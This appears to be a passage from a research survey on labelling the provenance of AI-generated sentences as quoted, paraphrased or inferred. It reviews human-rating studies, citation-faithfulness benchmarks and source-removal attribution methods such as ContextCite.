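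Summaries of conversations contain many conclusions of this sort. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, studied summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller model. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter, though people also call partners that. Ferracane and colleagues call this *circumstantial inference*, a conclusion supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. It made up about 38% of the errors they found in the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries and 1% of those in summaries by BART, an older model.

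They doubt that all of these deserve to count as errors, since speakers naturally leave out what both already know. The potential harm also varies, since a summary of a medical consultation that infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar could do more harm than one that guesses at a family relationship. The 38% is also less firm than it looks, because only one linguist, who was among the authors, categorized the errors, and nobody measured agreement.

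The three schemes would treat "their son Johnny" differently. Ferracane and colleagues count it as an error, while Havaldar and colleagues would probably accept it as an implied entailment. It also fits the "Out-Dependent" class under the usual assumptions about who collects a child from kindergarten. A labeling policy can avoid this dispute by marking the statement as inferred and letting the reader judge how strong the inference is. But the inference occupies only two words of a sentence that otherwise summarizes the conversation, so a model that labels whole sentences could easily mark the whole sentence as a paraphrase.

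The line between inference and model knowledge can be just as fine. In one conversation, a speaker plans to vote for "Biden", and the summary has "Joe Biden". Ferracane and colleagues class the added first name as world knowledge because it comes from outside the conversation. A strict rule would require a warning about it, though few readers would want one.

### A graded scale or fewer labels

If the boundaries between the categories are gradual, a scale might seem more natural than separate labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people agree when they can give graded answers in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets and had 50 people use a slider to rate the second sentence of each pair from definitely false to definitely true, given the first. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average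 of 39 ratings each.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether the ratings for each pair clustered around one value, as they should if disagreement were only noise, or around several. They checked both possibilities against ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second group that reappeared in the held-back ratings, so an average rating for those pairs would describe neither group. Raters divided, for example, over whether swatting something implies force, and over whether someone who "confesses that" something happened must be right about it.

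In a smaller experiment, ratings varied more when raters had more context. The variance was 0.34 when they compared two words, 0.41 when they compared two sentences containing those words, and 0.56 when they compared a full paragraph and a sentence. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also suggest that context gives people more material for guesses about what the writer meant, and answers based on long documents give them plenty of that material.

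These raters had only brief instructions, which limits what the study can show about expert labeling but makes it more relevant to readers, who will have even less training. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions light. Some linguists had argued for a precise definition of entailment with explicit limits on outside knowledge, while others wanted to record the inferences people ordinarily make, and the researchers followed the second approach. Provenance labels need some of both, because a model needs a rule to follow and readers need to understand the labels without studying that rule.

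A slider also measures how likely a statement is, not where it comes from. The ferry's run and the bridge's reopening are both inferences, but the first is close to certain if the assumptions hold, while a careful reader would doubt the second more. A scale could supplement the labels by separating the two, but it would not show the reader which passages to open.

Merging labels could improve agreement, but only if annotators confuse those labels with each other. In the earlier example, annotators matched on 71% of links and kappa was 0.53. If every mismatch was between quotation and compression, merging those two labels would raise kappa to 1. If the mismatches were all between compression and inference, the same merger would leave agreement at 71% but raise chance agreement to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so kappa would fall to 0.09. Zhu and colleagues published only one overall figure for each setting,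 so we can't tell from their results which merger would help.

TROVE and ReFInE are each inconsistent about whether a paraphrase is a quotation. Reserving "quoted" for exact copies, which a string search can find, removes that problem. Paraphrases and faithful summaries can then share the label "paraphrased", because a reader checks both by comparing the sentence with a passage. Anything else drawn from the sources would be "inferred", even if only two words of the sentence go beyond them. This is close to the distinction between explicit and implied, on which Havaldar and colleagues agreed well, though nobody has tested it on long documents with untrained readers.

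Some cases will remain doubtful, and the better default label depends on the reader. In the ten-statement example with a loss of 5, a reader who checks inferences loses less if the model labels a quotation as inferred than if it labels an inference as quoted. For that reader, the model should choose "inferred" in doubtful cases. But a reader who skips every inference would miss any sound statement that the model labeled "inferred" by default.

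## Human ratings of quoted, paraphrased and inferred answers

The choice of label matters partly because readers find some kinds of sentence more useful and some harder to check. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues measured both differences by having people rate answers ranging from raw search results to freely composed text.

### How the study worked

The researchers took 480 questions from four sets: real Google searches, similar searches with "Explain to a third-grader" in front, questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and requests for medical advice.

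Seven systems produced answers. The simplest listed snippets from the sources. For the next four, GPT-4 wrote an answer made mostly of quotations and then rewrote it in three ways. The paraphrased version reworded the quoted answer, the entailed version condensed it and could state conclusions, and the abstractive version could add outside information. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for supporting citations. The seventh was the public version of Google Gemini from August and September 2024.

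The raters were 31 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a screening test. The study used five measures:

- *Fluency*: how smoothly the whole answer reads, from 1 to 3.
- *Perceived utility*: how far the answer seems to address the question concisely and in a suitable style, from 1 to 3.
- *Citation precision*: the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence.
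- *Citation coverage*: the share of sentences whose citations together support every claim.
- *Time to verify*: how long a rater takes to decide whether a sentence is covered, divided by that rater's average for quoted sentences.

A precise citation can still support only part of a sentence. Gemini wrote that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The page it cited showed that the film used the song, but not that the song came out with the soundtrack in 2013.

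### What a stated conclusion adds

Fluency and perceived utility rose as answers moved further from the sources' wording. Perceived utility was more than 200% higher for the GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards than for the snippets. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 3 can't differ by more than 200%, so the researchers probably rescaled the scores. The comparison also starts from a very low base, a list of snippets averaging 236 words. Quoted answers did far better than the snippets, with about 74% getting the top rating for utility in the samples that the researchers searched for failures.

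When a quoted answer was rated below the top score, its paraphrased version got the top score 65% of the time and its entailed version 90% of the time. Some of this improvement is probably chance, because answers picked for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again. But this doesn't explain the gap between 65% and 90%. On the Wikipedia questions, the paraphrased versions had the same utility as the quoted answers, and the entailed versions had considerably higher utility.

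One of those questions was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations, which identified the first film's director as Enrique Dawi, "an Argentine film director", and the second's as Reg Traviss, "a British film director". It contained every premise but not the conclusion, "no". The entailed version began with "No" and gave both nationalities in one sentence. Among the low-rated quoted answers to the Wikipedia questions, 53% listed premises without a conclusion, compared with 10% or fewer in the other three sets.

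The paraphrased version was worse than either. It replaced the nationalities with Dawi's contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss's work in the British film industry. People often work in another country's film industry, so someone who read only the paraphrase couldn't be sure of the answer. The entailed version kept the nationalities, but it didn't cite the quotation that gave Dawi's nationality.

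A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct premises. To a question about whether Vavan and Kukuyevka are in the same country, the entailed answer began with "Yes" and then correctly placed one in Iran and the other in Russia. Gemini named a director born in 1956 as older than one born in 1937. Readers could catch both mistakes because the premises appeared next to the conclusion, which is a good reason to keep the quotations when a model adds an inference.

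### Support and time to verify

The table gives averages for each system. The first four coverage figures follow from the study's counts of unsupported sentences, and the study reports the last two directly.

| Type of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
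| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 15% |

Worledge and colleagues report that coverage fell by more than 50% from the most extractive system to GPT-4 with citations added afterward. Little of that fall came from inference, since coverage dropped only about five points between the quoted and entailed answers, and precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all the answers built from quotations. The large drop came when software searched for sources to cite for text GPT-4 had already written, and often picked passages that shared keywords with a sentence but didn't support it. However, the entailed answers had an advantage because GPT-4 condensed them from quotations it had already selected.

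Missing support was harder to see in the entailed answers than in the quoted ones. Of the quoted sentences that lacked coverage, 68% had no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In the entailed answers, 67% of the uncovered sentences had a sound citation that supported only part of the sentence.

Paraphrasing quotations increased the time to verify a sentence by more than 40%, and sentences in the GPT-4 answers with citations added later took about three times as long as quoted ones. The number of citations can't fully explain the difference. The GPT-4 answers had more citations to read, but Gemini's sentences had only one each and still took longer to verify than those in any of the answers built from quotations. Faulty citations weren't the cause either, because the pattern also held among fully covered sentences. Entailed answers were much shorter than quoted ones, but checking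 a whole answer took about as long or longer.

These times affect the earlier ten-statement calculation, which set the effort of any check at 0.3. Suppose 0.3 is the effort of checking a quotation, and effort grows in proportion to time. With a loss of 5, checking an inference that takes 1.4 times as long still gains the reader 0.80 − 0.42 = 0.38. If it takes three times as long, the reader loses 0.10 by checking and is better off skipping the inference. Checking stops being worthwhile when it takes about 2.7 times the effort of checking a quotation.

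Quotations were quick to verify partly because string matching had already confirmed their wording, and the guidelines told raters to trust it. Readers can't safely trust the wording of a model's quotations when nothing has checked them. For *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed an assistant to quote verbatim from research documents and gave it to 26 creative professionals. A matching program flagged 84 of its 1,340 quotations as doubtful, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong. The model had fabricated 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6.

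Software can prevent such errors by restricting what the model may write inside quotation marks, as GopherCite did. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a newer system of this kind, which takes a few seconds longer and scores lower on automatic measures of writing quality. The trade-off between exact wording and fluent answers seen in the models of 2024 therefore remains.

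### Accurate quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can still misrepresent its source. One question in the Worledge study was about the status of the right to property under India's constitution. The quoted answer, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", came from a multiple-choice exercise in which students had to decide whether the statement was correct. The statement is true, but it wasn't presented as fact there.

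In an example from the raters' guidelines, an answer quoted a sentence about isolating lithium by electrolysis, followed by "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" meant products such as batteries, ceramics and lubricants. Next to the first quotation, the phrase seemed to refer to electrolysis. A string search would find both sentences in the source, and the label "quoted" would be correct for each. A paraphrase would probably have had to name the uses, which would have corrected the mistake or made it easier to spot.

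Quotations can also appear without their speaker's name. When asked what happened to the fourth member of Destiny's Child, GPT-4 produced a string of first-person quotations beginning "I never left Destiny's Child". They came from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson, whom the answer never named. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies a similar fault in citations, which may omit information about the subject of the cited sentence that readers need to check it.

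Worledge and colleagues found only 3 citations taken out of context among 1,383 in quoted answers. The true number may be higher, because they looked for this fault only among citations that raters had marked as unsupportive. Raters also saw extracts of about 1,000 characters, so they would have missed any qualification elsewhere in the document. Even so, the risk of quoting out of context isn't a strong argument for replacing quotations with free composition, because the same fault affected 5 of the 193 citations examined in GPT-4 answers whose citations were added afterwards.

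### Newer measurements

The study measured citation rates on systems that have since changed. In 2024, most of Gemini's uncovered sentences had no citation. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found citations in 91% of responses from four AI search engines, with Gemini citing an average of 7.26 sources per response.

More citations haven't guaranteed better support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents that searched the web and wrote reports. The leading models' links worked at least 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. These figures aren't directly comparable with coverage because another AI model judged the claims. The method also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the passage, which may have lowered the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations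 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites quite different results from two other benchmarks, with citation accuracy of 78–94% in one and a top citation quality score of 65% in the other.

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison of quoted, paraphrased and inferred answers, but several have timed people checking AI output. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately false. Correct judgments took an average of 45.8 seconds when people had the full article, 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs, and 25.4 seconds with a model's explanation of the answer.

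The people who read explanations were the fastest but also the worst at spotting false answers. A short checking time can therefore mean that the reader checked less carefully. The Worledge study couldn't distinguish careful checks from careless ones, because the raters' own verdicts determined the coverage scores. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the relevant facts cut checking time from 62 to 47 seconds but made users more likely to accept wrong answers. But *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in AI summaries to passages in the source, and readers answered questions both faster and more accurately, especially when the summary contained errors.

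Irons and colleagues also found that people judged lists and summaries less accurately than single facts such as a study's location. For the longer answers, readers with the full article did significantly better than those with an explanation. Their advantage over readers with retrieved paragraphs was too small to be conclusive.

A related weakness of quote-only answers is that the reader depends on the model to select every necessary premise. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which five people checked claims against evidence that a model had chosen. They couldn't reach a decision 23% of the time. This fell to 5% when they could instead read down a list of all the candidate sentences, ranked by the model, and stop when they had enough. They also read fewer sentences, 2.48 on average instead of 3.85.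 The models ranked evidence well when one sentence was enough but much less well when a claim needed three or more. Quote-only answers are therefore most likely to omit a premise when the user has to combine several.

### Choosing by task

Worledge and colleagues recommend different kinds of answer for different tasks. They favor quotations when errors could have serious consequences and the sources already contain what the user needs, as when a lawyer searches for case documents. They recommend free composition for brainstorming and other low-stakes work. Turning a medical consultation into clinical notes is harder, because the stakes are high and the text needs rewriting. For such work, they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers that experts then check. They acknowledge that no type of answer they tested was both very useful and easy to verify.

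*EvidenT* (2026) describes a company assistant designed for the first kind of task. It answers from fragmented internal records. Its designers discourage the model from reasoning or making assumptions, and say it isn't meant for synthesis. This design works when an organization knows what its users will ask, but a general assistant can't easily tell whether someone asking about two film directors is settling a bet or writing an obituary.

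Worledge and colleagues also suggest mixing types within an answer, quoting the important points and writing the rest more freely. For the film question, a model could give the four quotations and add "No", marked as an inference. This would be close to a labeling policy, but the study didn't test it. Its raters saw quotation marks and citation numbers, but nothing that distinguished a paraphrase from an inference or from model knowledge. They rated how useful an answer seemed, and many couldn't have known whether it was true. The results help estimate what readers gain from a stated conclusion and how much longer it takes to check, but not whether a label would shorten the check or make readers more careful. The times also don't show how often people would check by choice, because the raters had to check each cited sentence.

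Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, sketch an interface that would mark direct quotations, paraphrases and deductions, and show when a deduction rests on an assumption. Their example is a company report that gives "total revenue" of $847.2 million. They asked four commercial systems for the company's revenue. One repeated the figure, one quoted it with some of its context, one rounded it, and one reported it simply as "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. A conventional check would pass all four answers as supported. They propose testing whether annotators can tell the categories apart and whether readers find them useful, but they haven't yet built the interface or tried it with readers.

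## Tests of whether models choose the right label

Such an interface needs a model that assigns the categories correctly. Researchers have tested this with two designs. In the first, a model receives a finished text and its source documents and labels the sentences. In the second, a model answers a question and labels each sentence as it writes. The first design is easier to score because every model labels the same sentences, but the second is closer to how a labeling policy would work.

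### Labeling a finished text

Zhu and colleagues used TROVE, their collection of hand-labeled summaries and answers, to test 11 models with 6 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each sentence in a summary or answer, a model had to find the source sentences and label each link as quotation, compression, inference or other.

The models worked under two conditions. With direct prompting, they read the documents themselves, in pieces if the documents were too long. With retrieval, three search programs first ranked the source sentences, and the models saw only those that at least two programs ranked in their top ten.

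The scores combine *precision*, the share of the model's links that match the reference, and *recall*, the share of the reference's links that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The overall score averages the results for finding sources and labeling links. In the last column, a link counts only if both its source and its label are correct.

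| Model | Overall, direct | Overall, retrieval | Source correct, retrieval | Source and label correct, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 49.0 | 62.7 | 36.9 |
| Kimi | 31.1 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 34.3 | 52.2 | 19.2 |

Retrieval raised the overall score of all 11 models, with the largest gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Retrieval also limited how well the models could do, because the search programs found only about 77% of the true source sentences and the models never saw the rest.

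Model size affected labeling more than source tracing. The two Qwen2.5 models found sources about equally well, but the larger one scored nine points higher when the label also had to be right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models handle the relations better. However, DeepSeek-V3 has almost fifty times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B and did no better with retrieval. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores may also overstate the models' ability, since the researchers used pass@5, which normally gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds.

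### Which labels GPT-4o confused

Zhu and colleagues also published counts of the labels GPT-4o gave the links it had traced correctly, which separates mistakes about the label from mistakes about the source. The table shows the counts with retrieval and omits 28 links whose reference label was "other".

| Reference label | Labeled quotation | Labeled compression | Labeled inference | Labeled other | Correct |
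|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 1,042 | 533 | 110 | 5 | 62% |
| Compression | 423 | 1,600 | 562 | 12 | 62% |
| Inference | 56 | 311 | 299 | 6 | 44% |

Across all the links, GPT-4o chose the reference label 59% of the time, while always answering "compression" would have been right 52% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was about 0.33, compared with 0.49–0.62 among the human annotators. This is a weak result, especially because GPT-4o had drafted the labels that the annotators then corrected.

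Errors on inferences matter most for a labeling policy. GPT-4o labeled 55% of the true inferences as quotations or compressions. In the ten-statement calculation, this kind of error did more harm to a reader who checks only what the model marks as inferred. A string search would catch the 56 inferences labeled as quotations but not the 311 labeled as compressions. The "inference" label was also unreliable when GPT-4o did use it. It matched the reference only 31% of the time, so most of the statements it led a reader to check would have been quotations or compressions.

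Retrieval raised the share of inferences that GPT-4o labeled correctly from 26% to 44%, but lowered the share of quotations it labeled correctly from 72% to 62%.

The wording of the test prompt may explain some of the 533 quotations that GPT-4o labeled as compressions. The reference labels counted paraphrase as quotation, but the prompt never mentioned paraphrase. It described quotation as copying with slight changes and compression as condensing, so a complete rewording as long as the original fits neither description.

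### Training a model to label as it writes

*GenProve* tests the second design. The model adds a tag to each factual sentence, containing one or more triples. Each triple consists of a document number, a sentence number and a relation, which can be quotation, compression or inference. The conclusion in the ferry example would look like this:

> The ferry ran on 5 March. (A, 1, inference), (B, 1, inference)

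The researchers built ReFInE, the dataset for this task, from a public collection of questions, documents and long answers. They numbered all the sentences, and GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence. Three annotators removed or corrected unusable and badly formatted examples. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences supported each answer sentence and whether the relation was right.

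ReFInE has 22,634 instances: 12,540 for supervised fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for evaluation. But the paper's counts of tags and triples imply only about 2,900 answers, so an "instance" may be a single link instead of a whole answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the reference answers together with their tags. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was a weighted sum of two rewards:

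- *Text similarity*: for each sentence the model writes, the program finds the reference sentence closest in meaning and measures how much of its wording the two share in the same order. A sentence with no close match earns nothing.
- *Provenance F1*: for each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence in the model's answer and compares their triples. It then averages F1 over the reference sentences, again giving zero where there is no close match.

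Suppose the reference for the ferry sentence contains the two triples above. The table shows how different tags would score, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Triples the model writes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, 1, inference), (B, 1, inference) | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| (A, 1, inference) | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| (A, 1, inference), (B, 1, compression) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| (A, 1, inference), (B, 1, compression), (B, 2, quotation) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
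| (A, 1, compression), (B, 1, compression) | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0.00 |

A triple counts only if all three parts match. The last tag identifies both sources but scores no higher than a tag that cites two irrelevant sentences. Leaving out Source B scores higher than citing it with the wrong relation, even though a reader would need Source B to check the conclusion.

### Results by relation

The trained model, also called GenProve, had a higher provenance F1 than 14 other models, which received instructions, definitions and an example but no training on ReFInE.

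| Model | All relations | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

All 15 models did best on quotation, and most scored far lower on inference. Seven did worst on inference, and eight did worst on compression, the third relation. Quotations made up about 63% of the evaluation data, so a model could get a respectable total score while labeling almost no inferences correctly.

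GenProve scored 92.4 when the researchers graded only the choice of documents, ignoring sentence numbers and relations. Most of its errors therefore involved picking the wrong sentence or the wrong relation. In one example, the sentence "The final price of the deal was $44 billion" has the label "inference" even though it copies its source exactly, an error that a string search could have corrected.

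The researchers removed parts of the training one at a time to see which ones mattered. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, and had another AI model rate the answers and their tags from 0 to 5.

| Training | Provenance F1 | BLEU | Rating by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
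| No similarity reward | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| No provenance reward | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement in F1, from 32.5 to 50.5. Reinforcement learning added less than a point, though it improved the overall rating. Without the similarity reward, F1 rose to 60.3 but the answers moved much further from the references, so a developer who chose a model by F1 alone would have picked a version with worse answers. Without the provenance reward, F1 fell to less than half of what fine-tuning had achieved, so further training on the text alone can undo a model's ability to label.

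### Why a low score may not mean a wrong label

GPT-5's result shows how exact matching can mislead. It came eleventh of the 14 untrained models on provenance F1, behind several much smaller ones. But when three experts rated 200 of the test examples, GPT-5 had the highest average rating of the 14. On provenance, they gave it 3.17 out of 5, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.23.

One likely reason is that documents often repeat each other. If two pages give the same price for a company, a model can cite either, but it loses points if the reference lists the other or both. GPT-5's answers also shared less wording with the reference answers than most other models' answers. The score depends on pairing sentences across the two answers, so a good answer can lose points for being organized differently, even if all its labels are defensible.

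Experts gave GPT-5 0.63 out of 5 for inference and GenProve 1.94, but these scores also need careful interpretation. The rules required a zero whenever the reference contained an inference and the model's answer had none, so a model that quoted both ferry sources and drew no conclusion would get zero without mislabeling anything.

Annotator agreement also limits what a score can mean. If two careful annotators agree on 71% of links, a model that labels as well as either of them should match the reference labels about 71% of the time. It could score higher by learning one annotator's habits, but that would not make its labels more accurate. This limit is unknown for ReFInE.

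Some reference labels are also wrong. ReFInE's published example of an inference states that five footballers share the Premier League hat-trick record, with eleven each. The cited sentences give eleven for two of the players, nine for another and eight for the other two. Training on such an example teaches a model to present a false statement as a sound inference, and scoring against it would penalize a correct answer.

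### Tests of later models

Two newer projects use the same three labels. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using tools such as text recognition and a calculator. Each sentence of the model's answer cites a tool result and labels its relation to that result. The reward was stricter than GenProve's, because a single invalid citation or relation reduced it to zero. Provenance F1 was 70.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 90.5 after reinforcement learning.

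These figures show that reinforcement learning with a strict reward can improve labels considerably. They are hard to compare with GenProve's, because the answers averaged only 2.4 sentences, and a model wrote the reference labels, which automated checks then filtered. Yu and colleagues also didn't score any commercial model's labels.

*VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer questions about scientific papers from images of the pages and mark the regions that supported each answer. Its trained model scored 5.5 out of 100 when the page, section, region and relation all had to match, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models probably failed mostly at locating the evidence. On questions where the trained model found exactly the right pages, it scored 9.7 for regions and 9.2 for relations. The relation was also fairly easy to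 guess, since 77% of the regions were quotations.

Neither project tested the leading models of late 2026 on these labels. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a related task. The models labeled whether each source in a chain knew a fact by direct observation, from a witness's testimony or by hearsay. In chains without competing accounts, four models made no mistakes, while six labeled at least one piece of hearsay as testimony.

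In a second experiment, several web pages repeated a claim that came from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of 100 such claims as established, and they accepted 96% and 92%, respectively, of comparable claims with good independent sources. GPT-4o presented 72 of the 100 weak claims as established, although it identified 97 of them correctly when asked directly. A model can therefore recognize where a claim comes from and still not reflect that in its answer.

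When Jiao and colleagues passed GPT-4o's written summary to another step, 76 of the 100 resulting answers presented the claim as established. When they attached GPT-4o's own explicit label to the summary, the number fell to 3. This supports labeling between models, though it doesn't show that human readers would respond the same way.

### Deciding before searching for sources

A system can also sort sentences before it looks for their sources. In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no quote, one quote or several. Depending on the prediction, the system can skip the search, look for one match or use a slower method that considers pairs. The classifier uses only 24 features of the sentence, such as its length, reading ease and number of named entities, and has no access to the documents.

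| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "one" |
|---|---|---|
| WebGLM-QA | 64% | 63% |
| HAGRID | 71% | 71% |
| HAGRID, cleaned by hand | 96% | 84% |

On the two original datasets, the classifier was about as accurate as always answering "one". Batista and colleagues blame inconsistent citations in the data. For example, a simple statement about oxygen in the atmosphere had four references, while one about the atomic number of mercury had none. They went through HAGRID by hand, removed duplicates and decided how many references each sentence should have. The 96% result shows that simple features can predict those judgments, but they cleaned the test sentences as well as the training ones, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform on messier text.

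Sorting the sentences with a classifier first improved the search. On the cleaned data, a method that matched each sentence to its closest quote was right 71% of the time without the classifier and 75% with it. A method that could also choose pairs of quotes improved from 39% to 76%, mainly because the classifier stopped it from choosing pairs for sentences that needed only one. On the original datasets, the first method gained one or two percentage points and the second gained 17–22.

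*GenerationPrograms* (2025) moves the decision even earlier, by having a model compose text through explicit operations on source sentences, such as paraphrasing, compressing or combining them. The system can then label each sentence by the operation that produced it, without classifying the finished text. But the label would record the operation the model was supposed to perform, even if the model performed it badly. If the paraphrasing step dropped "many" from "many job sites", the sentence would still be labeled a paraphrase.

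### Sentences that no source supports

None of these tests covers all four labels of a complete labeling policy. TROVE contains no fabricated text because Zhu and colleagues built it from existing datasets. For ReFInE, the experts removed examples whose answers lacked support in the documents, so the resulting model never learns to mark a sentence as model knowledge, and the evaluation never tests whether it would. Every factual sentence needs one of the three relations, so a model that adds the ferry's size from memory must either break the format or mark the sentence as supported when it isn't.

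The classifier's "no quote" category doesn't fill this gap, because it is for phrases that need no quote, such as "in conclusion". A remembered fact about mercury needs a quote even if the documents contain none. When Batista and colleagues tried their system on summaries of a scientific paper, it rarely chose "no quote". It matched some of the summarizing model's made-up statements to seemingly random passages, because the search always returned the closest quote, however poor the match.

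*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which a separate program checks each citation after the model writes the text. If the cited passage doesn't support the sentence, the program looks for another that does. If it finds none, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review. In one case, a model wrote that a training method may need further alignment, but the passage it cited only compared that method with retrieval. The program kept the claim and flagged it, whereas the experts who built ReFInE would have discarded the example.

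An "unverified" mark doesn't show where a sentence came from. The model may have remembered it, made it up or inferred it from several passages that the program didn't consider together. The source is even harder to identify when the model already knew something that the documents also state. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that once a supporting passage is in the prompt, claims from memory and claims from the passage look alike to a detector that reads the model's internal state.

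## Removing sources to test whether cited passages were used

A model's internal state reveals little about where a claim came from, so researchers use removal tests and related experiments, in which they change the documents and run the model again.

### Citations attached after the fact

When a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that fits, as in the Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalization*.

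Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which parts of the network affected citing. Whether the model cited depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. A 20% boost to the components that favored citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate, at least in this small model and for single-fact questions.

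### Leaving out one source at a time

The simplest removal test runs the model once for each source, with that source left out. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines the results with the model's citations to sort documents into four groups.

| | Removal changes the output | Removal has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| Not cited | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

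Removing ten documents one at a time takes 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi tried it on individual examples rather than their full set of 7,405 questions. In one example, a cited document had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output. The cutoff for "influential" is usually the median score for the question, so about half the documents will pass it however small their effects are, which makes this result less striking.

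Comparing the outputs also misses some effects. Removing a document might lower the probability of "yes" from 99% to 70%, and the model would still write "yes". Faizan and Alharthi show that when a model is nearly certain of each word, a changed answer implies a real shift in its probabilities, but the probabilities can also shift without changing the answer.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the probabilities directly and remove many sources at once. The method has five steps:

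1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, giving each source an even chance of staying.
3. Show the model only that subset and the question, and compute the probability *p* that it would write the original response.
4. Convert *p* to its *logit*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit.
5. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit a formula that predicts the logit from the sources present:

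predicted logit = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v* is 1 for a source that is kept and 0 for one that is removed, and each source's weight *w* is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

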